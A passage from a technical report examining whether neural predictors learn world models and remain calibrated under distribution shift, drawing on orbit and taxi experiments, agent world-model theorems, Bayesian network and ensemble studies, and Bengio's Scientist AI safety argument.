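Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the missing force to design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, with nothing to indicate which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, so it had to learn the geometry of space from the data and did so imperfectly. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added small random errors to the inputs during training, so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

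Their network then learned different things depending on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, they could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal state almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). They call the first a Keplerian world model and the second a Newtonian one.

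A transformer can learn a representation of force from orbits. But the Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked a network without the force law. This counts against the hope that accuracy leads to general principles, at least when the test questions look like the training data. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better far outside its training data.

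Their setting was also easier than the original one. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. They limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more, which nobody could know about an undiscovered law.

In terms of the two gaps, the original orbit network probably fell short of the ideal posterior, because the data supported a better answer to the force question than the network gave. Newton's law can be written very briefly and fits every simulated orbit, so it would receive a large share of the weight under Bengio's simplicity prior.

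Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to give the force at the rest. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces. Within one solar system the masses are fixed, so the force is a constant divided by the squared distance, and someone who guesses this can work out the constant from a single example. Most of the models' answers were poor. Newton's law was surely in the training text of all three, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

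### What a robust agent must have learned

The theorems assume that an agent already copes with many situations, and show what it must have learned.

In the umbrella decision, carrying the umbrella is right whenever the chance of rain is above 0.25. Suppose the agent is told that a machine will make it rain with probability $q$, and that otherwise the weather will be as usual, with a chance of rain $p$. The total chance of rain is then $q + (1-q)p$, and an ideal agent starts to carry the umbrella when this reaches 0.25. If it switches at $q = 1/6$, then $p$ must be 0.1, since 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.1 = 0.25. An observer can therefore work out the usual chance of rain just from the agent's choices.

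Other changes make it matter whether an agent has learned causes or only correlations. If someone pushes a barometer's needle to "low" by hand, the chance of rain stays the same, but if the air pressure falls, the chance goes up. An agent that relies only on the correlation between low readings and rain will get one of these cases wrong.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version. If an agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind, an observer can reconstruct the whole causal model of the variables that influence the outcome, including those the agent never sees. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

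The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent has to do well after local changes to every variable in the environment, and after random mixtures of such changes. The agent is told what has changed, but this makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unannounced change is harder. The best decision has to depend on how the environment behaves. The agent's decision must not affect the environment on which its success depends. Carrying an umbrella and making an ordinary prediction meet this last condition, but steering a robot does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like the robot.

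As Richens and Everitt point out, the theorem does not show that training will produce such an agent. It also implies that if the data fit two different causal models, and nothing else shows which is right, no training method can guarantee good decisions after all these changes. For example, a predictor that learns only from barometer readings and rainfall may be unable to tell whether the barometer causes the rain.

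Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn to agents that act on their environment. They consider goals made up of steps, such as reaching one place and then another, and call the largest number of steps $n$ the depth. Suppose that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. For any action, let $P$ be the true probability that it leads from one given state to another. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ such that

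$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two predictions. For example, a robot might face a door that opens on some fraction of pushes. The observer lets it choose between the goal that the door opens at most $k$ times in the next 100 pushes and the goal that it opens more than $k$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. If it chooses "more than $k$" for values of $k$ up to about 30 and "at most $k$" for higher values, its behaviour reflects a probability of roughly 0.3 that a push opens the door.

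With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and about 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. The bound is much less useful for rare events. With $P = 0.001$ and a depth of 101, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable in this sense and still be badly wrong about the probability of a rare accident, which is the estimate that matters most for a guardrail.

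This theorem also has conditions. The environment must have finitely many states, its probabilities must not change over time, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The original proof also required that the agent see the full state and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these two requirements. For agents that choose at random, the new proof requires the agent's success rate to be more than half that of the best agent, and it gives a less accurate estimate.

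Richens and colleagues also prove that no similar result holds for an agent that cares only about the next step. Its choices can be optimal without usefully narrowing the range of possible probabilities. The 2025 theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a world model in a predictor without goals, which is what LawZero wants to build. The 2024 theorem does cover such predictors, if they are robust enough.

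### Unfamiliar games

The taxi and orbit networks are tiny by current standards. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is one of the more demanding tests of how today's largest systems handle new situations. The player gets no instructions or stated objective, so it has to explore, work out the rules, and build a model that predicts the effects of its actions (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In the six games of an earlier preview, each new level also introduced new mechanics (*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, 2025).

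According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation designed the games to be easy for people and hard for AI, and built environments that no player had seen before. A good score is therefore evidence that a system can do more than repeat patterns from its training.

Success in these games isn't evidence that a model can detect its own errors without feedback, because the games provide feedback constantly. If a model predicts that a red tile opens a door, it can test the prediction by stepping on the tile. A wrong prediction wastes a few moves. The preview allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game and ranked players by levels completed, using the number of actions to break ties. For the full version, *ARC Prize 2025* announced a score that would compare how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions. Errors would then lower the score more, but a player could still recover from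 them.

This kind of score does not measure confidence. Two players who guess that the red tile opens the door, one with 55% confidence and the other with 99%, get the same result if they take the same actions. But a predictor judging whether a new drug will harm someone may get no second attempt, and the difference between 55% and 99% could determine whether a guardrail blocks the drug.

### How far the evidence conflicts

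The theorems and the experiments are logically compatible. According to the theorems, a robust agent has a world model. The shortest-path taxi network was not robust, since one wrong turn usually broke its routes, so the theorems give no reason to expect a good map inside it. The random-walk network handled detours much better and did have a good map. This fits the idea that the theorems are a useful guide to real networks, although neither taxi network strictly meets their conditions.

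The orbit experiments are evidence against the stronger claim that training for accuracy will by itself produce a world model that carries over to new tasks, and the theorems don't support that claim either. The experiments show that a network can make nearly perfect predictions on familiar questions without having a usable law. But these networks were small and trained on a narrow range of data, so larger systems with more varied training might not fail in the same way.

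Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and several other things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean the probabilities that an observer could calculate from an agent's choices, whether or not the network stores them in a recognisable form. Beckmann and colleagues look for an internal map that the network uses. The inductive bias probe measures how a network learns new tasks. The random-walk network has a good map by Beckmann and colleagues' standard and an incoherent one when judged by the routes it produces, and both findings can be correct.

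The taxi case is the most worrying of these results for epistemic caution, because the network made errors even though its map was mostly accurate. It applied the map to the wrong intersection in situations that had hardly ever come up in training. A general predictor could likewise learn the right laws and still misjudge which ones apply to a new case. None of the tests in this section rewards a system for lowering its confidence when that happens.

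## Does a Bayesian predictor become uncertain on unfamiliar inputs?

A predictor that averages over many hypotheses can become less confident on a new kind of input when hypotheses that agree on all the training data disagree about that input. Many researchers have therefore expected Bayesian methods to cope well with distribution shift. Whether they do depends on which hypotheses the predictor considers and how much weight each one starts with, and even nearly exact Bayesian calculations have performed very badly on unfamiliar inputs.

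### How averaging produces caution

Suppose a factory owner wants to release a new compound into a river, and two hypotheses fit every past observation equally well. One predicts that the release will harm people, and the other predicts that it won't. If both have the same prior, their posterior weights are also equal, and the probability of harm is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Now suppose that the "no harm" hypothesis is 10 bits shorter than its rival. Under Bengio's simplicity prior it starts with $2^{10}$ = 1,024 times the weight, and it keeps this advantage because the data fit both hypotheses equally well. The probability of no harm is then 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. The predictor is now confident that there is no harm, although the evidence is the same as before. Its answer still counts as epistemically cautious in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because it is the ideal posterior.

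Ten bits is roughly the information in two random letters, so small choices about how to write hypotheses can matter a great deal. Bengio measures length in "some language" without specifying which, and a concept with a short name in one language may need a paragraph in another. He expects existing human theories to have short descriptions because the AI can refer to their encyclopedia entries, while a novel theory has to be written out. He sees this as an advantage, since it makes the AI less likely to overlook a theory that people already have. But a hazard nobody has described yet therefore starts with less weight than a familiar, reassuring explanation.

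Evidence can make up for a low prior. If a harmful hypothesis is 10 bits longer than the harmless one, its prior weight is 1,024 times smaller. Ten independent observations that are each twice as probable under the harmful hypothesis would make the two weights equal. Even without that evidence, 1,024 harmful hypotheses of this length would together weigh as much as the harmless one, and the probability of harm would be 0.5.

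Bengio's rule for rejecting dangerous actions looks at hypotheses one at a time. It blocks an action $a$ in context $c$ if there is any hypothesis $H$ for which

$$P(H, \text{harm} \mid a, c, D) > \text{threshold}$$

With a single harmful hypothesis that is 10 bits longer, the left-hand side is about 0.001, so the rule blocks the release only if the threshold is lower than that. With 1,024 such hypotheses, each contributes about 0.0005, so a threshold of 0.001 would allow the release even though the total probability of harm is 0.5. A guardrail therefore needs to check the total as well as the individual hypotheses.

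### Confidence far from the data

Bayesian reasoning can also remove uncertainty about inputs that look nothing like the data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a thought experiment with only two hypotheses, which disagree about every possible input. Data from one small region are enough to identify the right one, so the predictor becomes confident everywhere, including in regions where it has no data. This confidence is correct if one of the two hypotheses is true, but it comes from having so few hypotheses to choose from.

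The same thing can happen with infinitely many hypotheses. A Gaussian process is a prior over curves, which specifies how strongly the curve's values at any two points are correlated. In one common version, the correlation between points a distance $d$ apart is

$$k = e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$$

where $\ell$ is a length chosen in advance. After one exact observation, the share of the original variance that remains at distance $d$ is $1-k^2$. This is about 1% at a distance of $0.1\ell$, 63% at $\ell$ and almost 100% at $3\ell$, so the predictor returns to its initial ignorance as it moves away from the data.

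By contrast, a prior might allow only straight lines through the origin. One exact observation away from the origin then fixes the slope, leaving zero variance at every distance. Both predictors apply Bayes' rule perfectly to the same observation.

Neural networks can fall anywhere between these two cases. An infinitely wide network with a suitable prior on its weights (its adjustable numbers) is equivalent to a Gaussian process, so researchers can calculate its posterior exactly. D'Angelo and Henning did this for simple data in two clusters. For common network designs, the uncertainty did not reflect where the data lay, and networks of ordinary width behaved similarly. Some less common designs, such as networks that use cosine functions, come closer to the case in which uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

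D'Angelo and Henning argue that choosing a prior that always restores uncertainty far from the data conflicts with generalisation. A predictor that has learned Newton's law should be confident about planets in a solar system it has never seen. If it always became uncertain far from its training data, it would be useless there. Prior knowledge that extends beyond the data improves predictions and reduces uncertainty at the same time, but if it turns out not to apply, the predictor will be confidently wrong.

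### Corrupted photographs

Calculating the exact posterior is infeasible for a realistic network, so most experiments use rough approximations. When a Bayesian network fails, it is then hard to tell whether the posterior or the approximation caused the failure. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) largely removed this ambiguity by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that draws sample networks from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 specialised chips.

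They checked the samples by comparing independent runs. The runs agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and on 98% for film reviews. Some weights still differed greatly between runs, so the method had not explored the whole posterior. Even so, most of its predictions were probably close to the exact ones.

On ordinary test images, these Bayesian networks did better than both standard training and groups of separately trained networks, but the result reversed on corrupted images. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) report that the Bayesian average beat a single network with standard training by more than 5 percentage points on clean photographs. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time, compared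 with 69% for the single network.

The second paper found the same pattern in smaller networks. The researchers trained some on handwritten digits and tested them on images with added fog or brightness. One type of Bayesian network did no better than random guessing on these images, while a group of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, Bayesian versions of one design scored almost 20 points lower than versions trained the standard way. The Bayesian networks did relatively well on digits that had been rotated, stretched or moved.

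The explanation starts with the corners of the digit images, which are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the network multiplies the weight $w$ attached to it by zero, and the weight has no effect on any prediction in training. The data are equally probable whatever its value, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid D) \propto P(w) \times P(D \mid w) \propto P(w)$$

The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as its prior, so the weight has a random value in each sampled network. Standard training instead searches for the single most probable value. That value is zero because the usual prior is a bell curve centred on zero, so the trained network ignores the pixel.

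Suppose noise raises 100 of these pixels to 0.5, and their weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. The pixels then add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5 to the input of each artificial neuron they feed. Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't cancel the effect of these random amounts, because a typical neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A neuron whose input would otherwise be exactly zero therefore has an average output of about 0.2, which later layers process as if it were a real signal.

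Black corners are the simplest case of a problem that arises whenever some weighted sum of pixels is constant throughout training, because the data then do not constrain the matching combination of weights. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to digit images along the 50 directions that varied least in training. The noise hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected standard training. Along the 50 directions that varied most, both methods were about equally robust. The problem also helps to explain why the Bayesian networks coped better with rotated digits than with noisy ones, since random noise is more likely than rotation to break these constant patterns.

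The problem came from the prior, which assigns a pixel that was always black in training the same chance of mattering as any other. More computation would not have solved it, and cruder approximations often did better. In this report's terms, the resulting error is part of the gap between the ideal posterior and the truth.

But ignoring unfamiliar features is not always right. Suppose a control panel has a warning light that never came on during training. A standard network would give the light a weight of zero, so its predictions would not change when the light came on. Networks sampled from a Bayesian posterior would respond differently from one another, and their disagreement could alert an operator. The random weights that make a Bayesian network less accurate when a new feature is noise may therefore make it more cautious when the feature is meaningful.

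The accuracy figures alone don't show how cautious the Bayesian networks were. A network that is right 44% of the time could still be well calibrated if its average confidence were also 44%. In the earlier paper, Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks were good at detecting images from a different source. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that Bayesian averaging can give worse answers under distribution shift, but weaker evidence that it gives overconfident ones.

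Izmailov and colleagues also tried a different prior, which keeps weights close to zero along directions that hardly vary in the training inputs. It made the Bayesian networks more accurate on many corrupted images and brought them close to the groups of ordinary networks, but they still did worse than a single ordinary network on images with altered contrast. Using this prior means assuming that anything constant in training will be irrelevant in use, so a network that used it would also largely ignore the warning light.

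### When every hypothesis is false

In those experiments, the set of possible networks included good ones, since standard training found them, but the posterior remained too spread out. When the model is misspecified, the posterior can instead narrow to a single false hypothesis.

Suppose a predictor considers only two hypotheses about a drug, that it harms 1% of patients or that it harms 20%. The drug actually harms 2% of adults and 60% of children. In a trial of 1,000 adults, 20 are harmed, so Bayes' rule favours the 1% hypothesis by a factor of more than $10^{64}$. The predictor then gives a 1% risk of harm for a child, with no disagreement between plausible hypotheses to signal that the estimate may be wrong. A larger trial of adults would make the predictor more confident.

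Suppose the predictor instead has two better hypotheses. One is that the drug harms 2% of everyone, and the other is the truth, that it harms 2% of adults and 60% of children. Both fit the adult trial equally well. With equal priors, the predicted risk for a child is (0.02 + 0.60)/2 = 31%, which is still too low but high enough to make a doctor hesitate. If the true hypothesis takes 5 more bits to write down, because it has to mention age, its weight falls to 1/33 and the predicted risk falls to about 4%. To answer well here, the predictor must include the true hypothesis and also give it enough prior weight.

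Bengio and colleagues address misspecification by requiring the set of hypotheses to contain at least one correct causal model. They define a correct model as one that yields the true probabilities, $P^*$, when the predictor takes it as given. They also require every model in the set to have a prior probability above zero.

They think this requirement can be met because the hypotheses may use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. They appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following fixed rules. Every known scientific model should then be expressible as one of their hypotheses. This set of hypotheses is much larger than the set of two drug hypotheses or the set of all settings of one neural network.

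The argument makes it plausible that the set contains a correct hypothesis, provided that the world follows rules a program could express. It does not show that this hypothesis will have much weight. If the correct model is 1,000 bits longer than a cruder model, its prior weight is $2^{-1000}$ times that of the cruder one. Enough data can overcome this difference, but only if the two models make different predictions about that data. For example, a trial of adults cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that differ only about children.

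Bengio's earlier essay makes the more modest claim that the set would contain the correct hypothesis, or at least the best one people could reach by combining existing theories consistent with the data. If the set contains only the best reachable hypothesis and not the correct one, the predictor may still be misspecified wherever the existing theories are wrong.

Bengio and colleagues add two requirements that bear on new situations. First, as the dataset grows without limit, it must reveal everything about the correct causal model that observation could reveal. This rules out a dataset that only ever covers adults, for example, but it guarantees little about any particular finite dataset. Second, every future event must follow a causal mechanism that also operated in the past, such as a law of physics. Knowledge of a mechanism then carries over to new cases, and so does any remaining doubt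 about it. The paper leaves open whether the posterior from a real, finite dataset would reflect the hazards that matter.

### Approximating the posterior with several networks

Few people can use 512 chips to sample from a posterior. The most common substitute that needs less compute is a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' predictions, and their disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

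Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives the usual measure of disagreement:

$$I = \mathcal{H}(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } \mathcal{H}(\text{each prediction})$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. Suppose one network puts the probability of harm at 0.99 and another puts it at 0.01. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. The disagreement is the difference, about 0.92 bits. If both networks had returned 0.5, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero, so all of the uncertainty would count as chance.

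Deep ensembles only partly match the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is nearly exact. The ensembles' predictions were closer to it than those of one standard approximation and about as close as those of another, but still clearly different. Ensembles also did better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the corrupted images, because each member had standard training and ignored the dead pixels. Their good record under distribution shift is therefore not evidence that they approximate the posterior well.

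A small ensemble can also miss a hypothesis. If training leads to a certain kind of solution only 1% of the time, ten networks have less than a 10% chance of including it, however plausible it is given the data. Bengio worries most about this kind of error, since an extra hypothesis that wrongly predicts harm only makes the system too cautious. He suggests using a second, more exploratory system to search for hypotheses, and making sure that the AI considers every theory in the scientific literature. Ideally, the AI would then miss only those plausible hypotheses that people had also missed.

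A more basic problem is that disagreement among large networks may not measure a lack of data. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied simplified networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. They assumed that each network has more adjustable weights than data points and that training does not penalise large weights. Under some mild further conditions, they proved that averaging the predictions of infinitely many such networks gives exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide network.

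Write $h(x)$ for one network's prediction and $h_\infty(x)$ for the infinitely wide network's prediction. Since $h_\infty(x)$ is also the ensemble's average, the variance within the ensemble is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\right]$$

Disagreement within the ensemble measures how much the answer would typically change if the network were made infinitely wide. It does not, in general, measure how much the answer would change with more data. If the infinitely wide network is confidently wrong about children, large networks will give similar answers, so the ensemble will show little disagreement. The theorem covers only the simplified networks, but Dern and colleagues found a similar, less pronounced equivalence for ensembles of ordinary neural networks in an experiment on Californian house prices.

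Kirsch found that averaging can also reduce disagreement. He took 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and divided them into equal groups, with group sizes ranging from one to twelve. He then measured the disagreement between the groups' average predictions on photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on. The larger the groups, the less they disagreed, and the less useful their disagreement was for telling the house numbers from familiar images.

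If the individual networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of groups of twelve have a standard deviation of only 0.2/√12, or about 0.06. The predictions within each group still vary as much as before, but the group averages don't show it.

Kirsch suggests that a single large network may do something similar internally, by averaging over many parts that would give different answers. In his tests on handwritten digits, the networks in an ensemble of ten disagreed less when they were wider, even on pictures of clothing, while accuracy hardly changed. Disagreement was still higher on clothing than on digits, and it distinguished the two slightly better in the wider ensembles. A system that flags inputs above a fixed level of disagreement could therefore stop detecting unfamiliar ones when its networks grow, even if disagreement is still higher on those inputs.

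Kirsch also recovered much of the missing disagreement from one wide network by selecting ten different subsets of its weights that could each classify the digits. This shows that a large network can contain varied smaller ones, but it is weaker evidence that the network normally averages over them, because the procedure searched for subsets that differed. A simpler version of the method gave mixed results on large image classifiers, and Kirsch notes that the shrinking disagreement could have other explanations.

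None of these experiments used a language model, although Kirsch raises the possibility that the largest models are affected too. Training ten separate frontier models just to compare their answers would be extremely expensive. Asking one model the same question ten times is much cheaper, but all ten answers come from the same weights, so they can all agree even if another model trained on the same data would answer differently. Models from different companies offer more variety, but they learn from much of the same text and can share its mistakes.

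## How does the Scientist AI argument connect accuracy with epistemic caution?

Bengio and colleagues want to train a single predictor to output the ideal posterior's probabilities directly, so that its uncertainty would not depend on how much several networks disagree. A predictor close enough to the ideal posterior cannot be confident where the posterior is uncertain, so accuracy implies caution. The proof of this step is short. It is much harder to show that the predictor will be close to the posterior on the questions people actually ask, and this part of the argument rests mainly on assumptions.

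### Facts and claims

Bengio and colleagues would separate facts from claims, as in the newspaper example, before training, in a process they call contextualisation. Unless a text is clearly a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proof, it becomes a communication act, which is a record that somebody said something, including the source, place and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The record would state only that the society made this claim in 2025.

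If the sorting works, every record is true, even when the claim inside it is false. This matters because Bayes' rule treats the data as certain. If a false statement were recorded as a factual observation, the ideal posterior would give it a probability of 1, and no contrary evidence could lower that.

In the diamond example, the honest predictor lost points wherever a thief had fooled the labellers. Contextualisation would instead record that a labeller wrote "the diamond is in the vault", which is true. An honest predictor can then predict the label correctly and still give a low probability that the diamond is there.

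Some text has no truth value, so Bengio and colleagues reword it as a statement about who said it. "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", and "torture is wrong" becomes a record that a certain person said so, which people can accept whatever their views on ethics. Bengio and colleagues therefore claim accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false, and do not promise that their system would find the truth about morality.

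Sorting factual statements from communication acts takes judgement. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about an earlier version of the argument, Bengio (2025) classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. But LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although it is neither a single measurement nor a theorem. The cautious policy is to treat all such cases as claims, but this leaves very few factual records outside mathematics and scientific measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect rare sorting errors in any case, and propose handling them with data-quality checks and extra uncertainty.

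### Learning whether a claim is true

A shortage of factual records is a problem because a predictor is corrected only on the questions that training scores. If nearly every record about a subject has the form "someone claimed x", the network could become very good at predicting claims without learning to answer "is x true?".

This is why Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider whether a claim is true whenever it explains the claim. They treat that truth as a latent variable, an unobserved factor that helps explain the observations.

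Suppose a local blog reports that a bridge is closed. The bridge is closed on 5% of days, and the blogger posts such a report with probability 0.6 when it is closed and 0.01 when it is open. The probability that the bridge really is closed is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.03}{0.0395} \approx 0.76$$

There is no record of whether the bridge was closed, but the blog posts provide evidence. If the network estimated that the bridge was closed on half of all days, it would predict a report on about 30% of days. Reports actually appear on about 4% of days, so training would correct the error.

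The blog posts alone don't settle the matter, however, because reports would be just as frequent if the bridge closed on only 1% of days and the blogger posted a false report on 3.4% of the others. A reported closure would then have a 0.15 probability of being real. The same difficulty arose in the epidemic example, where the early case counts fitted very different peaks. The network needs other evidence, such as traffic counts or ferry bookings, to tell the two explanations apart. Without that evidence, the ideal posterior averages over both.

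A second trained component, the Explainer, chooses which latent variables to consider. It proposes a few statements that might be relevant to a question, and sometimes a structure that links them, such as a chain of causes. The predictor, not the Explainer, estimates how likely the statements are to be true.

Suppose the question is whether there will be a traffic jam tomorrow, and the Explainer proposes "the bridge is closed". The predictor assigns a probability of 0.76 to the bridge being closed, and a probability of 0.9 to a jam if it is closed and 0.2 if it is open. The probability of a jam is then 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.2, or about 0.73. With many latent variables there are too many combinations to add up, so the system would sample some of them and average the results. Bengio and colleagues use $Q$ for the final probability, including this averaging if the system uses it.

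Training also penalises inconsistent probabilities. If the network gives the jam a probability of 0.4 when asked directly, but its other answers imply 0.73, at least one of those answers has to change. But consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate. A network that puts the closure at 0.1 and the jam at 0.27 is consistent (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27), but its probabilities are far from what the evidence supports. The Explainer can also leave out a relevant possibility. It must always propose the truth of the blogger's claim, but it doesn't have to propose that the blogger confused this bridge with another one.

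### A target with one minimum

Bengio and colleagues require the training objective, $J$, to satisfy

$$J(P_n) = 0, \qquad J(Q) > 0 \ \text{ for every } Q \neq P_n$$

A predictor that differs from the ideal posterior on even one permitted question has a loss above zero. This applies to a predictor that imitates people and to one that always hedges.

They state this as a condition on whatever objective engineers choose, and list efficient approximation of the posterior as an open problem. Engineers can't directly penalise the difference between $Q$ and $P_n$, because nobody can calculate $P_n$ for realistic questions, so the objective has to use the records and the consistency of the network's answers instead.

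Knowing where the minimum is also doesn't show how accurate a predictor near it will be on any particular question. Suppose the loss were the weighted average of the squared difference between $Q$ and $P_n$, and some question had a millionth of the total weight. Answering 0.99 where the ideal posterior is 0.09 would add only 0.81 millionths to the loss. Most questions will get much less weight than that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about $10^{235}$ strings of 50 tokens. Only a tiny fraction are meaningful statements, but training can cover very few even of those, so the network has to generalise to the rest.

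### What counts as a failure of caution

The formal definition of epistemic caution starts from someone using two thresholds to interpret the predictor's probabilities. They read a probability near 1 as "true", one near 0 as "false", and anything in between as "unknown". The worrying error is a "true" or "false" reading when the ideal posterior would be read as "unknown".

For a level $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the predictor fails on a question if

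$$Q > 1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n < 1 - \rho, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n > \rho$$

At level 0.1, an answer is confident if it is above 0.95 or below 0.05. An answer above 0.95 is a failure if the ideal posterior is below 0.90, and an answer below 0.05 is a failure if the ideal posterior is above 0.10.

| Trained predictor, $Q$ | Ideal posterior, $P_n$ | Failure at level 0.1? |
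|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | No, the posterior is above 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.94 | 0.10 | No, the predictor is not confident enough |

The last row shows how narrow the definition is at a single level. The predictor is off by 0.84, but this doesn't count as a failure there because its answer is just below the threshold for confidence. The same pair does count as a failure at level 0.5, and the pair 0.97 and 0.92 counts as one at level 0.07. An answer that leans towards "true" fails at some level exactly when the posterior's doubt is more than twice the predictor's. For 0.97 and 0.92, the predictor's doubt is 3% and the posterior's is 8%.

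No network will avoid every failure, so the definition concerns how common failures are. Let $\lambda_n$ be the distribution of questions that the predictor is asked in use. A predictor in training is epistemically cautious at level $\rho$ if the share of failures under $\lambda_n$ goes to zero as training compute grows. It is epistemically cautious without qualification if this holds at every level. For a finished network, one can set a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for this share. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, for example, the network may fail on at most one question in a thousand.

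A predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is never confidently wrong, so caution is worthless without accuracy. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a predictor accurate only if it approaches the ideal posterior, is epistemically cautious, and has "semantic coverage", which means that it doesn't confidently rule out what the person asking had in mind. For example, "The bank will fail this spring" could be about a lender or a riverbank, and if the context doesn't settle which, the predictor's probability should reflect both readings.

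### From convergence to caution

The central premise is Assumption 4.13 in their paper. Write $Q_t$ for the predictor after $t$ steps of training. The assumption is that there are tolerances $\delta_t$ that shrink to zero such that

$$\lambda_n\big(\,|Q_t - P_n| > \delta_t\,\big) \to 0$$

The predictor's error exceeds a tolerance on some share of the questions it is asked in use, and that share shrinks to zero even as the tolerance shrinks.

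Caution follows directly from accuracy (Proposition 4.14). At level 0.1, every failure of caution has $Q$ above 0.95 and $P_n$ below 0.90, or $Q$ below 0.05 and $P_n$ above 0.10, so the two differ by more than 0.05. Once $\delta_t$ falls below 0.05, every failure is a question on which they differ by more than $\delta_t$. The share of such questions goes to zero, so the share of failures does too. The same proof works at any level $\rho$, with $\rho/2$ in place of 0.05.

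The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the predictor converges to the ideal posterior on $\lambda_n$, the questions met in use. A predictor that does this has no serious problem with distribution shift, so the proof assumes the generalisation that one would most like it to establish. The X-ray and taxi networks did well on familiar inputs and badly on others, and the proof gives no reason to expect a Scientist AI predictor to be different.

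The requirement on the objective offers some support. If training drove the loss to zero, the predictor would match the ideal posterior on every permitted question, however unfamiliar, so distribution shift would do no harm. But no finite training run reaches zero loss, and the argument gives no rate at which the errors shrink. Bengio and colleagues describe their accuracy claims as asymptotic, meaning that they hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and note that the error rate need not fall steadily on the way.

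They add that any network with finite training may be overconfident on some questions that rarely come up. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions. The comparison better fits the gap between the ideal posterior and the truth than the gap between a trained network and the ideal posterior. Before anyone had studied objects moving close to the speed of light, the evidence strongly favoured Newton's laws, so an ideal posterior could easily have been as confident in them as scientists were.

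LawZero acknowledges that its formal safety case does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes, which can still be serious. A predictor that fails on one question in a million satisfies almost any reasonable tolerance for average error, even if that question is whether a new pathogen spreads through the air.

### Probabilities as facts

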